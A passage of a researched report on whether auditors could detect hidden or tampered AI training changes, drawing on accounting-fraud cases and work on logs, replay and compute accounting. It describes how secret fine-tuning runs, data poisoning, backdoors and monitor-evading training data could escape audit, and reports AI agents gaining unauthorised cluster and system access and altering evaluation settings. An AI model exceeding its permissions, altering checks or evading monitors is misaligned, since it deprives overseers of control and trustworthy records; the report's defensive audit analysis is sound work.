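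Ernst & Young then did its own review, asking HealthSouth for every amount moved out of the three accounts in May and December 2001 and testing a sample. The committee's chairman, James Greenwood, said the lists for two of the accounts included nothing from the business unit Vines was mainly responsible for. The committee's staff found that the auditors had not examined any of that unit's items under $5,000 in the third account. The auditors concluded that the allegation was unfounded. Lamphron tried to phone Vines only after that, to tell him the result, but did not reach him.

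Lamphron defended this approach. He said auditing rules required him to inform management at a level above the suspected fraud, and the email was specific enough to investigate without speaking to Vines first. The email had not mentioned that the entries were small. He also said the review covered every division, so if Vines's two colleagues had been doing the same thing elsewhere, as Vines had testified, the review should have found their entries too. He believed any further question would have produced "another lie, another fake document".

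He may be right about further questions to HealthSouth, given the altered invoice. But Vines no longer worked there and wanted to expose the practice. He could have told the auditors about the $5,000 limit and the forged invoice in a single phone call, and they could then have asked for different records. Not calling him first was poor execution, even if no rule required it. Ernst & Young later agreed to pay $109 million to settle with HealthSouth's shareholders, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives.

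ISA 240 now gives more guidance on this situation. Under paragraph 55, an auditor who suspects fraud still begins by asking "the appropriate level of management", and must evaluate any investigation the company carries out. If the suspicion involves management, paragraph 65 requires the auditor to promptly tell the board or its equivalent and discuss with it what further tests the audit needs. Lamphron told the chairman of HealthSouth's audit committee only after both investigations had finished.

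### Who finds frauds, and what that measures

By most counts, outside auditors were the first to expose only a small share of known frauds. At WorldCom, internal auditors found the false entries. Auditors did not expose the fraud at HealthSouth. Greenwood said that one or more of the company's finance chiefs had reportedly gone to the Justice Department because of a new law that made senior officers personally certify the accounts.

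A small share might seem to show that audits do little good, but it leaves out every fraud that executives decided not to attempt because they expected an auditor to catch them. In this invented example, 100 executives are tempted to falsify their accounts under a weak audit, and another 100 under a strong one:

| | Weak audit | Strong audit |
|---|---|---|
| Executives tempted | 100 | 100 |
| Frauds attempted | 100 | 30 |
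| Frauds found first by auditors | 20 | 3 |
| Frauds found first by others | 30 | 12 |
| Frauds never found | 50 | 15 |
| Auditors' share of known frauds | 40% | 20% |

The strong audit prevents 70 frauds, but its auditors find a smaller share of the frauds that are eventually discovered. This is because the audit deters the careless executives, whose frauds auditors would have caught most easily. The people who still commit fraud have a way around the tests.

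Counting who came forward first is also a poor way to measure who helped uncover a fraud. Employees see false entries while the company is making them, whereas an outside auditor may arrive months later. An auditor's awkward question can frighten someone into confessing, and the count would then credit that person instead of the auditor.

None of this proves that audits deter much fraud, since we would also see a small share if audits neither caught nor deterred anyone. To tell which is true, researchers would need to compare similar companies that faced different tests. The allegation about HealthSouth's sites in states with separate audits is close to such a comparison, but it concerns one company, and the fraud continued at other sites.

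Employees are a less reliable safeguard than their record might suggest. Vines was afraid of losing his job, so he did not report the entries while he worked at HealthSouth. Henze complained, and managers passed her over for promotion. She said Owens told her she could not have the post because she would not do what "they" wanted. She considered telling people outside the company but decided to use its compliance department, as employees are normally told to do.

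### What no test of the ledger can reach

If several people inside the company agree to lie, the auditor can pick out a false entry for testing and still accept it. HealthSouth's accountants forged invoices. The SEC says that when the auditors asked for a list of a site's assets, staff also produced a new version that replaced the vague label "AP Summary" with the name of a specific asset the site did not own. The amount stayed the same, so adding up the list would not have revealed the change.

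Paragraph 22 of ISA 240 requires auditors to investigate further if something makes them believe that a document may not be authentic, but a good forgery may give them no reason to believe that. Paragraph 57(d) requires them to reconsider earlier evidence and assurances, including when the circumstances point to collusion, but only after they have found a misstatement due to fraud. This could then expose a large scheme quickly, because one forged invoice would cast doubt on everything else the same people had supplied.

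An agreement that nobody has recorded is harder still to find. Suppose a company sells $5 million of goods in December, and its chief executive promises the buyer over dinner that it can return everything in March. The invoice, delivery record and payment are all genuine and match the accounting entry, so the auditor has no reason to question the sale. A large return in March would be a strong clue if the audit were still under way, but before then the auditor would probably learn of the promise only from someone who knew about it.

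## Could an auditor know that an AI developer's training records are complete?

An auditor of company accounts can check for missing journal entries by adding the year's entries to the opening balances and comparing the result with the closing balances. Training records have no balances that must match in this way. If someone deletes the only log of a fine-tuning run, no total will be wrong, and the auditor will have no reason to think the log existed.

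Any records missing from an audit may be the best evidence. Auditors who can only question a secretly loyal model tend to learn nothing, but *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that monitoring the training data picked out the planted examples even at the smallest share tested, about 3% of the data. An executive who knew this would want to keep such examples out of any dataset an auditor might see.

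Arms inspectors have a similar problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the International Atomic Energy Agency's distinction between verifying that declarations are correct and verifying that they are complete. Training records are correct if the recorded runs happened as described, and complete if there were no other runs.

Researchers have worked on three methods that might help an auditor check whether training records are complete: keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter, re-running parts of the training, and accounting for the chips' time. They designed these methods for treaties, outsourced training and disputes over who owns a model. The comparison with an accounting completeness test is this report's own.

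### What a training run leaves behind

Different people can alter each kind of training record. Permissions vary between companies, but a common arrangement looks like this:

| Record | What it shows | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Code commits | Each edit to the training code, with its author and date | Engineers add commits, and administrators can rewrite the history |
| Configuration files | The settings for a run | The engineers running it |
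| Data lists | Which files the model trained on, and in what order | Data teams and storage administrators |
| Job-scheduler logs | Who used which chips, and for how long | Administrators of the computing cluster |
| Loss curves | How the model's error fell during training | The engineers running the job, whose code reports the numbers |
| Checkpoints | The model's weights at intervals | Anyone who can write to the storage, including staff who delete old copies to save space |
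| Approvals | Who agreed to a run or a change | The approvers, and administrators of the system that holds the approvals |

An executive may have none of these permissions but can give orders to people who do. The records also corroborate each other less than they seem to, because the same engineer often starts a run, writes its configuration file, reports the loss and decides which checkpoints to save.

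Outsiders can rarely tell which records a developer keeps, or for how long. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the makers of closed models such as Claude and Gemini disclose so little that people who use the models cannot learn how their training went. Developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek release the finished weights and varying amounts of information about data and methods. A few open-source projects, such as OLMo and Pythia, publish the weights, the data and the training recipe. Even a published recipe may leave out abandoned runs and the messages approving changes.

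Baker and colleagues point out that companies have their own reasons to keep training data, such as reusing it and tracking down bugs. Those reasons would not stop somebody from discarding the records of a run they wanted to hide.

### Logs that nobody can secretly alter

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) warns that people can remove, edit or regenerate unprotected logs after training without leaving a sign. The usual protection is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives a very different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that give the same string.

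To protect a whole log, a developer can link the hashes into a chain by including each hash in the input for the next. In this invented example, the hashes are much shorter than real ones:

| Day | What goes into the hash function | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | "Run 101 started with data list A" | 7c1e |
| Tuesday | "Run 102 started with data list B" + 7c1e | 52b9 |
| Wednesday | "Run 101 finished" + 52b9 | e04d |

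If someone changes "data list A" to "data list C" in June, Monday's hash is no longer 7c1e. This changes Tuesday's input, which changes Tuesday's hash and then Wednesday's. Removing Tuesday's record also breaks the chain. Anyone who knows that the last hash used to be e04d can recalculate the chain and detect either change.

However, a person who controls the log could alter a record and recalculate every later hash, and the new chain would be consistent. The developer therefore has to publish the last hash or give it to someone outside its control, which makes the hash a cryptographic commitment. The outsider doesn't need to see the log, and the developer can add a random number to each record so that nobody can work out its contents by guessing and hashing the guesses.

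With a long log, it helps to arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. The software hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. To prove that a particular record is among a million, the developer needs to supply only about 20 hashes. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces the idea of using cryptography to timestamp documents to Haber and Stornetta in 1991. Certificate Transparency, the public logs of the certificates that identify websites, now uses Merkle trees across the internet. *Atlas* (2025) applies the same method to AI development, linking hashes of the data, settings and weights from one stage to the next.

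Sealing training records prevents later edits, but it doesn't make the records true. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that when customers pay another company to fine-tune a model, the company could enter false numbers before sealing the records. It could also leave something out. If an engineer runs a fine-tuning job and never logs it, the hash chain is still intact and every hash still matches.

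Someone could also alter a record before the developer lodges the hash. If the developer lodges one at the end of each month, a person who tampers with a record on the 2nd has about four weeks to hide the change. Lodging a hash every few minutes would leave much less time. The PCAOB gave audit firms less time to finish their files for a similar reason.

Still, commitments force a dishonest developer to decide what to hide before it knows what an auditor will ask. If HealthSouth's auditors had held a hash of the original asset list, they could have detected that staff had given them a relabelled version.

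### Running parts of the training again

An auditor can test whether the records are complete by rerunning part of the training. If starting from one checkpoint and using the recorded code, settings and data reproduces the next checkpoint, the record probably includes everything that affected the weights in between.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced a version of this for people who need to prove that they trained a model, or to check work done on other people's computers. It has four steps:

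1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the data for each step and a hash of that data.
2. The checker finds out where the starting weights came from. If the developer claims that they were random, they must pass a statistical test. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own proof.
3. The checker selects the intervals in which the weights changed most, since a forger's shortcuts tend to produce large jumps.
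4. The checker repeats the training from the start of each selected interval and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end of it.

The check on the starting weights serves the same purpose as an auditor's check of an opening balance. Without it, a developer could train a model in secret, present the result as the starting point and keep accurate records only from then on.

Repeating an ordinary training run doesn't give exactly the same result, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101. AI chips split long sums into many pieces and combine them in varying orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same computation can give different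 results on different hardware, or even on the same hardware with a different schedule, and that the differences can build up over a run.

Jia and colleagues measured how quickly a repeated training run drifts from the original, using a small image classifier and a scale on which 1 is the distance between two models trained independently. The distance was about 0.001 after one repeated step and about 0.96 after all 78,000, so the repeated model ended up almost as different from the original as an independently trained one. A software setting that removes some of the randomness cut the final distance to about 0.57, but it slowed training and made the model less accurate.

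An auditor therefore has to repeat short stretches and allow for small differences. Unfortunately, a small malicious change could fit within the allowance.

Later researchers showed that a dishonest trainer could forge logs that pass this check for less than the cost of honest training, as *SciCheck* (2026) recounts. A scheme that made forgery as expensive as training might deter someone who had stolen a model and wanted a cheap way to claim it as their own, but an executive who controlled the company's chips might still be willing to pay the full cost.

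### Checking which data went in

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a method intended to catch anyone who lies about the data, however many resources they are willing to use. The developer provides a transcript containing the data, code and checkpoints. Two additions make the transcript harder to forge.

The first is a rule that the developer must calculate the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. If the developer later changes one document, the hash changes, and the rule produces a completely different order. This makes it very hard to start from a finished model and invent a dataset that would have led to it.

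The other addition relies on the fact that a model temporarily does unusually well on examples it has just seen. If the transcript lists certain documents as training data between checkpoints 8 and 9, the model's performance on them should jump at checkpoint 9. Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Checking 1% of the data was enough to reveal invented checkpoints and the removal of data from training. They estimated that the new checks took 1.3% as much compute as training.

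The test is much weaker against secret additions, because the checker can't test the model on documents nobody has disclosed. When the researchers secretly added 5% more data from a different source to one of the 18 segments, the memory test did not detect it. The weights moved further than usual in that segment, and repeating the training there revealed the addition. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and that the method can't yet find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input.

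This is a serious gap for anyone looking for management override, since planting a secret loyalty might take only a small addition. The rule about data order also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where a developer rewards a model for good answers, because the data doesn't exist until the model produces it.

### Making training repeat exactly

An auditor would not need to allow for small differences if training gave exactly the same result every time. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained the language model OPEN-1B this way in 2026. They fixed the order of all sums, data batches and exchanges between chips, so an ordinary computer can repeat any step and get the same weights to the last bit. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each step.

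If someone had added one unlisted document to a step, repeating that step would almost certainly give a different hash. However, training was about five times slower than with normal, optimised software. An auditor would also have to repeat the particular step that included the unlisted document. OPEN-1B's training had about 85,000 steps, and repeating them all would take as much computation as training the model again. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each check a few.

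Exact repetition may slow training less on hardware other than the graphics chips that most developers use, where fixing the order of the sums reduces speed. Google used fully deterministic infrastructure to train its first Gemini models, according to Baker and colleagues, and its own chips are well suited to this. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as difficult to deploy in optimised training, and instead allows for the differences that hardware produces even when the developer is honest.

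Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduced the computation needed by replaying only a random 1% of training updates. At every update, their system adds a compressed fingerprint of the model's weights to a signed chain. With a model of 2 billion parameters, the system made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. In tests on a smaller model, it almost always detected when data had been added, removed or substituted in amounts large enough to poison a model.

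In those tests, the tampering was spread evenly through the run. If an auditor replays a random 1% of updates, tampering confined to *k* updates has a 0.99^k chance of escaping replay. The chance is about 5% for 300 updates and 99% for one, although one update may not be enough to teach the model much. The replays also run on the trainer's own machines, under a sealed program that Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot forge or modify. This assumption may be reasonable for researchers submitting results to a public leaderboard, but it is riskier when the suspect can give orders to the engineers who run the machines.

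Xia and colleagues have an independent auditor do the replays instead. The developer seals its records first, and only then does the auditor choose steps at random. In a run of 200 steps, checking 10 gives these chances of selecting at least one bad step:

| Bad steps in the run | Chance of selecting at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 41% |

If only one of the 200 steps were bad, the auditor would have to check 190 of them to have a 95% chance of selecting it. Xia and colleagues also tried concentrating on steps with unusual jumps in the loss or the weights. The most suspicious steps included 9 of the 15 in which they had changed the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update.

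A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove the need for sampling. It is a mathematical certificate that a computation was correct, which anyone can check without seeing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that cover every update in a run and confirm that it used the committed data and weights. Liu and Sharma think this approach is usually too slow. They cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, about 1/200 the size of their largest model.

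Storage is a smaller obstacle. To repeat a training step exactly, an auditor needs the weights and other saved data, including two running averages that the training software keeps for each weight. At four bytes a number, a checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights would take about 12 terabytes. Storing it would cost about $540 at the price Baker and colleagues use for a storage drive, $90 for two terabytes.

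### Working back from the released model

Replay is most useful when the auditor starts with the weights that customers are using. The hash of those weights should match the hash of the last recorded checkpoint. If somebody secretly fine-tuned the model after that checkpoint, the hashes will differ, however small the run was. The auditor can then work backwards, checking that each stage began with the weights the previous stage produced.

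This comes close to the ledger test and is less likely to miss changes that cancel out. A pair of ledger entries can cancel exactly, but two training updates are very unlikely to, because each depends on the weights left by the one before. Comparing hashes proves only that the chain has no breaks, though. The auditor has to replay a stage to know that the recorded data produced its weights, and needs assurance that the weights offered for checking are the ones on the servers.

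A missing run could also influence the released model indirectly, through its training data. Suppose an engineer secretly trains a second model and uses it to write examples for the first. The data list would include the examples, and replay would confirm that the first model trained on them, but neither would reveal the run that created the second model. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, so an auditor would need records of where each dataset came from and would have to apply the same tests to any models that wrote the data.

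### Accounting for the chips' time

The other way to look for missing runs is to start with the hardware, since training uses chips and a developer has a limited number of them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it had not trained a very large model by showing that its recorded work adds up to the full capacity of its data centres. Researchers call this compute accounting.

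Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips. In 30 days they supply

10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7,200,000 chip-hours

If the logs account for 6.9 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours, 300,000, or 4.2%, are unexplained. That gap is too small to hide a run of a million chip-hours, but it could hide 300 fine-tuning runs that each used 100 chips for 10 hours. Each of those runs would take only 1,000 chip-hours, or 0.014% of the total, so an auditor could notice one only if the logs accounted for about 99.99% of the chips' time.

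The gap could hide even the full training run of a small model. OPEN-1B took 48 chips about 28 days to train, or roughly 32,000 chip-hours, even though the training ran at a fifth of the normal speed, and nine runs of that size would fit in the gap.

An honest developer would have unexplained time too. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that jobs at the Shanghai AI Laboratory failed often and that chips sat idle for long periods while staff evaluated models. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) counted about 1.4 million jobs on one cluster over two and a half years. Only 75% of the jobs succeeded, and chip faults caused about 1% of the failures.

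This suggests that an engineer could hide a run more easily by recording it as a failed job or a routine test, among many similar entries, than by leaving a gap in the log. *SAKURAONE* (2026) found that on another cluster for developing language models, small jobs were the most numerous, while large ones used most of the chips' time. An auditor who looked only at the largest jobs would cover most of the hours but miss a small fine-tuning run, as HealthSouth's auditors missed entries below their size limit.

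A run can also hide inside a genuine job. The scheduler may show that a job held 1,000 chips for a day, but not how hard they worked. Baker and colleagues put the share of a chip's capacity that a job actually uses at anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. One of their solutions is to calculate how long the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of the peak achieved)

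Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10^24 operations on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. The run needs about 694,000 chip-hours at 40% of peak speed and 556,000 at 50%. If the auditor assumes 40% but the engineers achieved 50%, the developer has about 139,000 chip-hours left for undeclared work. The auditor could assume a higher percentage to be safe, but then an honest developer with less efficient software couldn't account for all its chip-hours.

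Training software adds further uncertainty by repeating some calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10^25 operations that performed 1.5 × 10^25 for this reason. A developer could use the same explanation to hide a secret run half as large as the declared one.

A meter on the power supply would be independent of the developer's software. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that power readings alone are weak evidence of how much computing took place. The energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the chip's settings and even the numbers themselves, all of which the operator controls. Even under much stricter conditions, the operator could hide several per cent of capacity, hundreds of times more than the 1,000 chip-hours in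 the example.

Baker and colleagues designed their proposals for treaties about projects that use thousands of chips for months, where a gap of a few per cent may be tolerable. Someone hiding a small fine-tuning run from an auditor needs only a much smaller gap.

The run might not use the company's chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) looks for undeclared data centres by measuring electricity use on the national grid, but 100 chips would draw far too little power to stand out. An executive could also rent chips. At $2 an hour per chip, the price Baker and colleagues assume in one of their calculations, 1,000 chip-hours would cost $2,000. If the executive charged the rental to the company, the invoice might be the best evidence of the run.

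### Which missing runs an auditor could find

Each method works on different omissions. The table assumes that the developer lodges its hashes promptly and that the auditor can check the weights on the company's servers:

| What is missing | Lodged hashes | Replay and matching checkpoints | Accounting for chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record that someone deleted after lodging its hash | Found | Found only if the auditor needs it to repeat a step | Found only if it explained a lot of chip time |
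| Extra data in a recorded run | Missed | Found if the auditor repeats the right step, and the change is too big to pass as rounding | Usually missed |
| An unlogged fine-tuning run on the released model | Missed, unless the auditor also has a hash of the released weights | Found, even if small | Missed unless large |
| An unlogged run that made a separate model | Missed | Missed | Found only if large and on the company's own chips |

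An auditor could therefore be fairly confident of having a complete chain of checkpoints for a particular released model, if the developer had prepared for the audit before training began. The auditor's confidence about the data would depend on how much of the training they could repeat. No auditor could be similarly confident that the records covered every model the developer had trained. A small model used only inside the company could go undetected by all three methods, even if it generated some of the next model's training data.

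## Could training changes be selected and tested like journal entries?

An AI developer may make thousands of changes while preparing one model, from edits to the training code to new batches of data. An auditor could not examine them all properly, even with a complete list, but could select some based on who made each change, when, and with what explanation, as auditors already do with journal entries. Selection therefore transfers fairly well, but testing the selected changes is harder. A false journal entry misstates something the auditor can check, whereas training data can do harm without containing anything false.

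### Warning signs in a list of changes

Paragraph .61 of AS 2401, the PCAOB's fraud standard, lists features that inappropriate journal entries often have. Most of these features have a rough equivalent in AI training. The table is this report's own adaptation of that list, except for the last row, which draws on paragraph .60's mention of software that lists entries someone tried and failed to record.

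| Warning sign in a ledger | Similar sign in training records | Why an auditor might look at it |
|---|---|---|
| An entry by someone who rarely makes them | A change by someone who rarely makes them | An executive may avoid the engineers who usually do the work, because they would ask questions |
| An entry after the books have closed | A change after the final safety evaluation | The developer may release a model that its evaluators never tested |
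| An entry with little or no explanation | A change with no description | A stated purpose would give the auditor something to check |
| An entry outside the usual controls | A change that skipped review | Nobody else had a chance to object |
| An entry in a seldom-used account | Data from an unusual source | The developer's usual filters may not have screened it |
| An entry in an account with complex transactions or large estimates | An edit to reward or grading code | This code scores the model's answers during training, so a few altered lines can affect everything it learns |
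| An entry that the software rejected | A change that reviewers rejected and someone resubmitted | The person may have changed how it looks but not what it does |

Round numbers, another of the PCAOB's warning signs, would be useless here because engineers routinely choose them, as in a batch of exactly 10,000 examples.

Every sign in the table can have an innocent explanation. An engineer who finds a bug at three in the morning may fix it without waiting for a reviewer. A change after the final safety evaluation may fix a problem that the evaluation found, although the developer should then repeat the evaluation.

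The author's name on a training change is a weaker clue than the name on a journal entry. Where AI agents write most of the code, as they do at Anthropic, the records may show the same agent as the author of most changes, whoever wanted them. The auditor would need to see what instructions the agent received and who gave them. The agent may also have made the change without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters although nobody had told them to. They also changed evaluation settings, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

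### The edits to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa after a change skipped review. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to Grok's system prompt, the written instructions that a model receives along with a user's message. Editing a system prompt changes how a deployed model responds but leaves its weights as they were, so this was not a change to Grok's training.

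xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the edit took place on 14 May and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI admitted that whoever made it had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

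xAI announced three remedies in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. It would also have a team on duty around the clock to deal with problem answers that its automated systems missed.

The extra checks make it harder for an employee to act alone, but an executive could order the reviewers to approve an edit. Publishing the prompts is a better safeguard against executives, because outsiders can read the new instructions and complain. Outsiders would still need a way to confirm that Grok is using the published prompt.

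Outsiders also have only xAI's word that the edits were unauthorised. An auditor with the change log could see whose account made each edit and how the edit bypassed review, then ask whether anyone had requested it.

A prompt edit is easier to examine than a training change. It is in plain language, and anyone with access can test its effect by removing it and asking the same questions again. A training change may consist of thousands of examples, and testing the model without them requires retraining it.

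### Narrowing 4,000 changes to six

Suppose a developer logs 4,000 changes in the four months before it releases a model. These invented figures show how an auditor might narrow them down:

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| All logged changes | 4,000 |
| Changes that could have affected the released model | 1,500 |
| Changes with at least one warning sign | 240 |
| Changes with at least two warning signs | 24 |
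| Separate items, after grouping related changes | 6 |

The auditor begins by setting aside 2,500 changes to documents, internal tools and unrelated models. To decide which changes to keep, the auditor gets a list of the files that the training and evaluation runs loaded, and keeps every change to any of them. The auditor also keeps changes to any other model that generated training data for this one. This is safer than relying on the engineers' own labels, since someone could file a harmful change under "documentation".

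Software then counts the warning signs in each change. Of the 24 changes with at least two, 19 belong to a single repair after a storage failure, so the auditor treats them as one item. With the other five, that makes six items.

The most questionable step is the cut from 240 to 24, because a harmful change might have only one warning sign. As with journal entries, the auditor should have a good reason for leaving out the rest. The auditor could have an AI model read the other 216 and look for anything odd. The auditor would also be wise to examine a few of them at random, so that nobody can be sure of escaping review by avoiding a second warning sign.

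Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In August, while assembling records for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic came across some relevant transcripts that the scan had missed and found a fourth incident in them.

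It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

A list of 4,000 changes is therefore not a technical obstacle. However, Anthropic knew what to look for, because a model that goes online usually leaves web addresses in its transcript. An auditor looking for override would not know what the harmful change looked like. The fourth incident also shows that a good search can't make up for missing records. An auditor who suspected that executives had corrupted Claude would need a different company's model to do the reading.

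### What would count as support

Auditors can check a journal entry against an invoice or a contract. For each training change, they could instead ask who approved it and what it was for, then rerun the training without it.

Approval is the weakest evidence for a training change, as it is for a journal entry. Evidence of the change's purpose is better if it dates from before the change, as the results of an experiment that led to it would. A rerun relies least on anyone's word. The auditor repeats the training from the last checkpoint before the change, leaves the change out, and compares the result with the released model.

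For the six items in the example, the support might be:

| Item | Warning signs | Evidence of approval and purpose | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations from a new supplier | Unusual source, no description | The contract, the invoice and the original request for the data | Retrain without the conversations |
| An edit to the grading code in the last week | Sensitive code, made after the final evaluation | Approval from the person responsible for the code, and a record of the problem it fixed | Retrain with the old grading code |
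| A new mix of training data, set by a research director | Rare author, skipped review | Approval from someone who does not report to the director, and an experiment that favoured the new mix | Retrain with the old mix |
| 40 examples about politics | Rejected and resubmitted, no description | The reviewer's objection and the reply to it | Read all 40, then retrain without them |
| An AI agent's edit to a data filter | No description, skipped review | The agent's instructions, and the name of the person who gave them | Retrain on data from the old filter |
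| 19 changes after a storage failure | Skipped review, made after the final evaluation | The report on the failure | Compare the hashes of the restored files with those of the originals |

The cost of a rerun depends on when the change happened. At $2 an hour per chip, rerunning a small fine-tuning run would cost $2,000, but a rerun would cost close to $10 million if the change came near the start of a training run of 5 million chip-hours. The auditor might have to try the change on a smaller model instead and hope it has the same effect.

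Rounding can make two runs of the same training produce different models, so the auditor also needs to repeat the training with the change left in. Otherwise, a difference between the models might come from rounding alone.

The auditor must also ask the models questions that would reveal what the training changed. If the 3,000 conversations taught the model to favour one company whenever a user mentions a certain name, both models might give the same answers to every question that leaves the name out.

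### When the data looks harmless

WorldCom recorded running costs as equipment, and an auditor could have shown that the entries were false by checking what the company had bought. But a training example often makes no claim that could be true or false, and there are no rules like those in accounting for what a dataset should contain.

Some planted data is recognisable when someone reads it but hard to find. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added a few harmful documents to the data. For models of every size, 250 documents were enough to teach a backdoor that made them produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase, but 100 were not.

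The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but corrupting them did not take a larger number of harmful documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, or fewer than two words in every million. Souly and colleagues found that the number of harmful examples, not their share of the data, also mattered most in fine-tuning.

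Teaching a model a lasting loyalty might take more examples than teaching it to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Still, an auditor shouldn't dismiss a change just because it is small, as HealthSouth's auditors did with entries below their limit.

Other data contains nothing a reader would recognise as a problem. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. The researchers instructed a model to love cats, had it write lists of numbers, and discarded anything that contained more than numbers. A second model trained on the remaining lists sometimes picked up the fondness for cats. An auditor could read every list and find no reason to object.

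It is uncertain how much this matters for real training. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect required both models to start from the same weights. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also tended to disappear when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. But Nief and colleagues used small open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

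Software that screens training data can miss harmful examples too. In a deliberately one-sided test at Anthropic, described in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded.

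The monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, and the researchers never deployed the resulting models. The important detail for management override is the practising against the monitor. An outside attacker may have no access to a developer's monitor, but an executive could have staff or AI agents test as many versions of the data against it as they liked. HealthSouth's accountants had a similar advantage. An auditor would do better to bring their own monitor and keep it off the company's computers.

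Data that is nearly harmless by itself can also become harmful when mixed with other data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a model on 5,000 planted examples meant to make it answer in German, but it never did. When they mixed the same examples with 100,000 clean ones, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained a particular name, and never otherwise. In a test of harmful behaviour, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% under one system prompt but not under an ordinary one. The models were small, and the researchers built the training datasets for the experiments.

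This means an auditor can't reliably test a suspicious batch by training a small model on it alone and seeing whether anything goes wrong. Reruns are also harder to interpret, because the backdoor disappears whether the auditor removes the planted examples or the clean ones. An auditor who removed only the clean batch could end up accusing the person who added it.

Removing one change at a time can also miss harmful changes. Suppose someone adds 500 harmful documents in two changes of 250 each, and 250 are enough to create the backdoor. Removing either change leaves the backdoor in place, so neither appears responsible. With six suspicious changes, there are 2^6 = 64 combinations to keep or remove. Testing them all would cost about $128,000 if each fine-tuning run took 1,000 chip-hours, and would be far too expensive for a large training run.

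The auditor can save work by removing all six changes at once. If the model still misbehaves, the cause is probably something else. If the misbehaviour stops, the auditor can put the changes back one or two at a time until it returns.

An AI system might help decide which examples to read. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes one that predicts from a dataset how a model might become misaligned, then flags the rows likely to contribute. It assesses each row by predicting what would happen if a model were trained on many rows like it. The results from Clarke and colleagues suggest that this method can mislead, since a row's effect may depend on the very different rows around it. The system also uses its forecast for the whole dataset, which may partly compensate.

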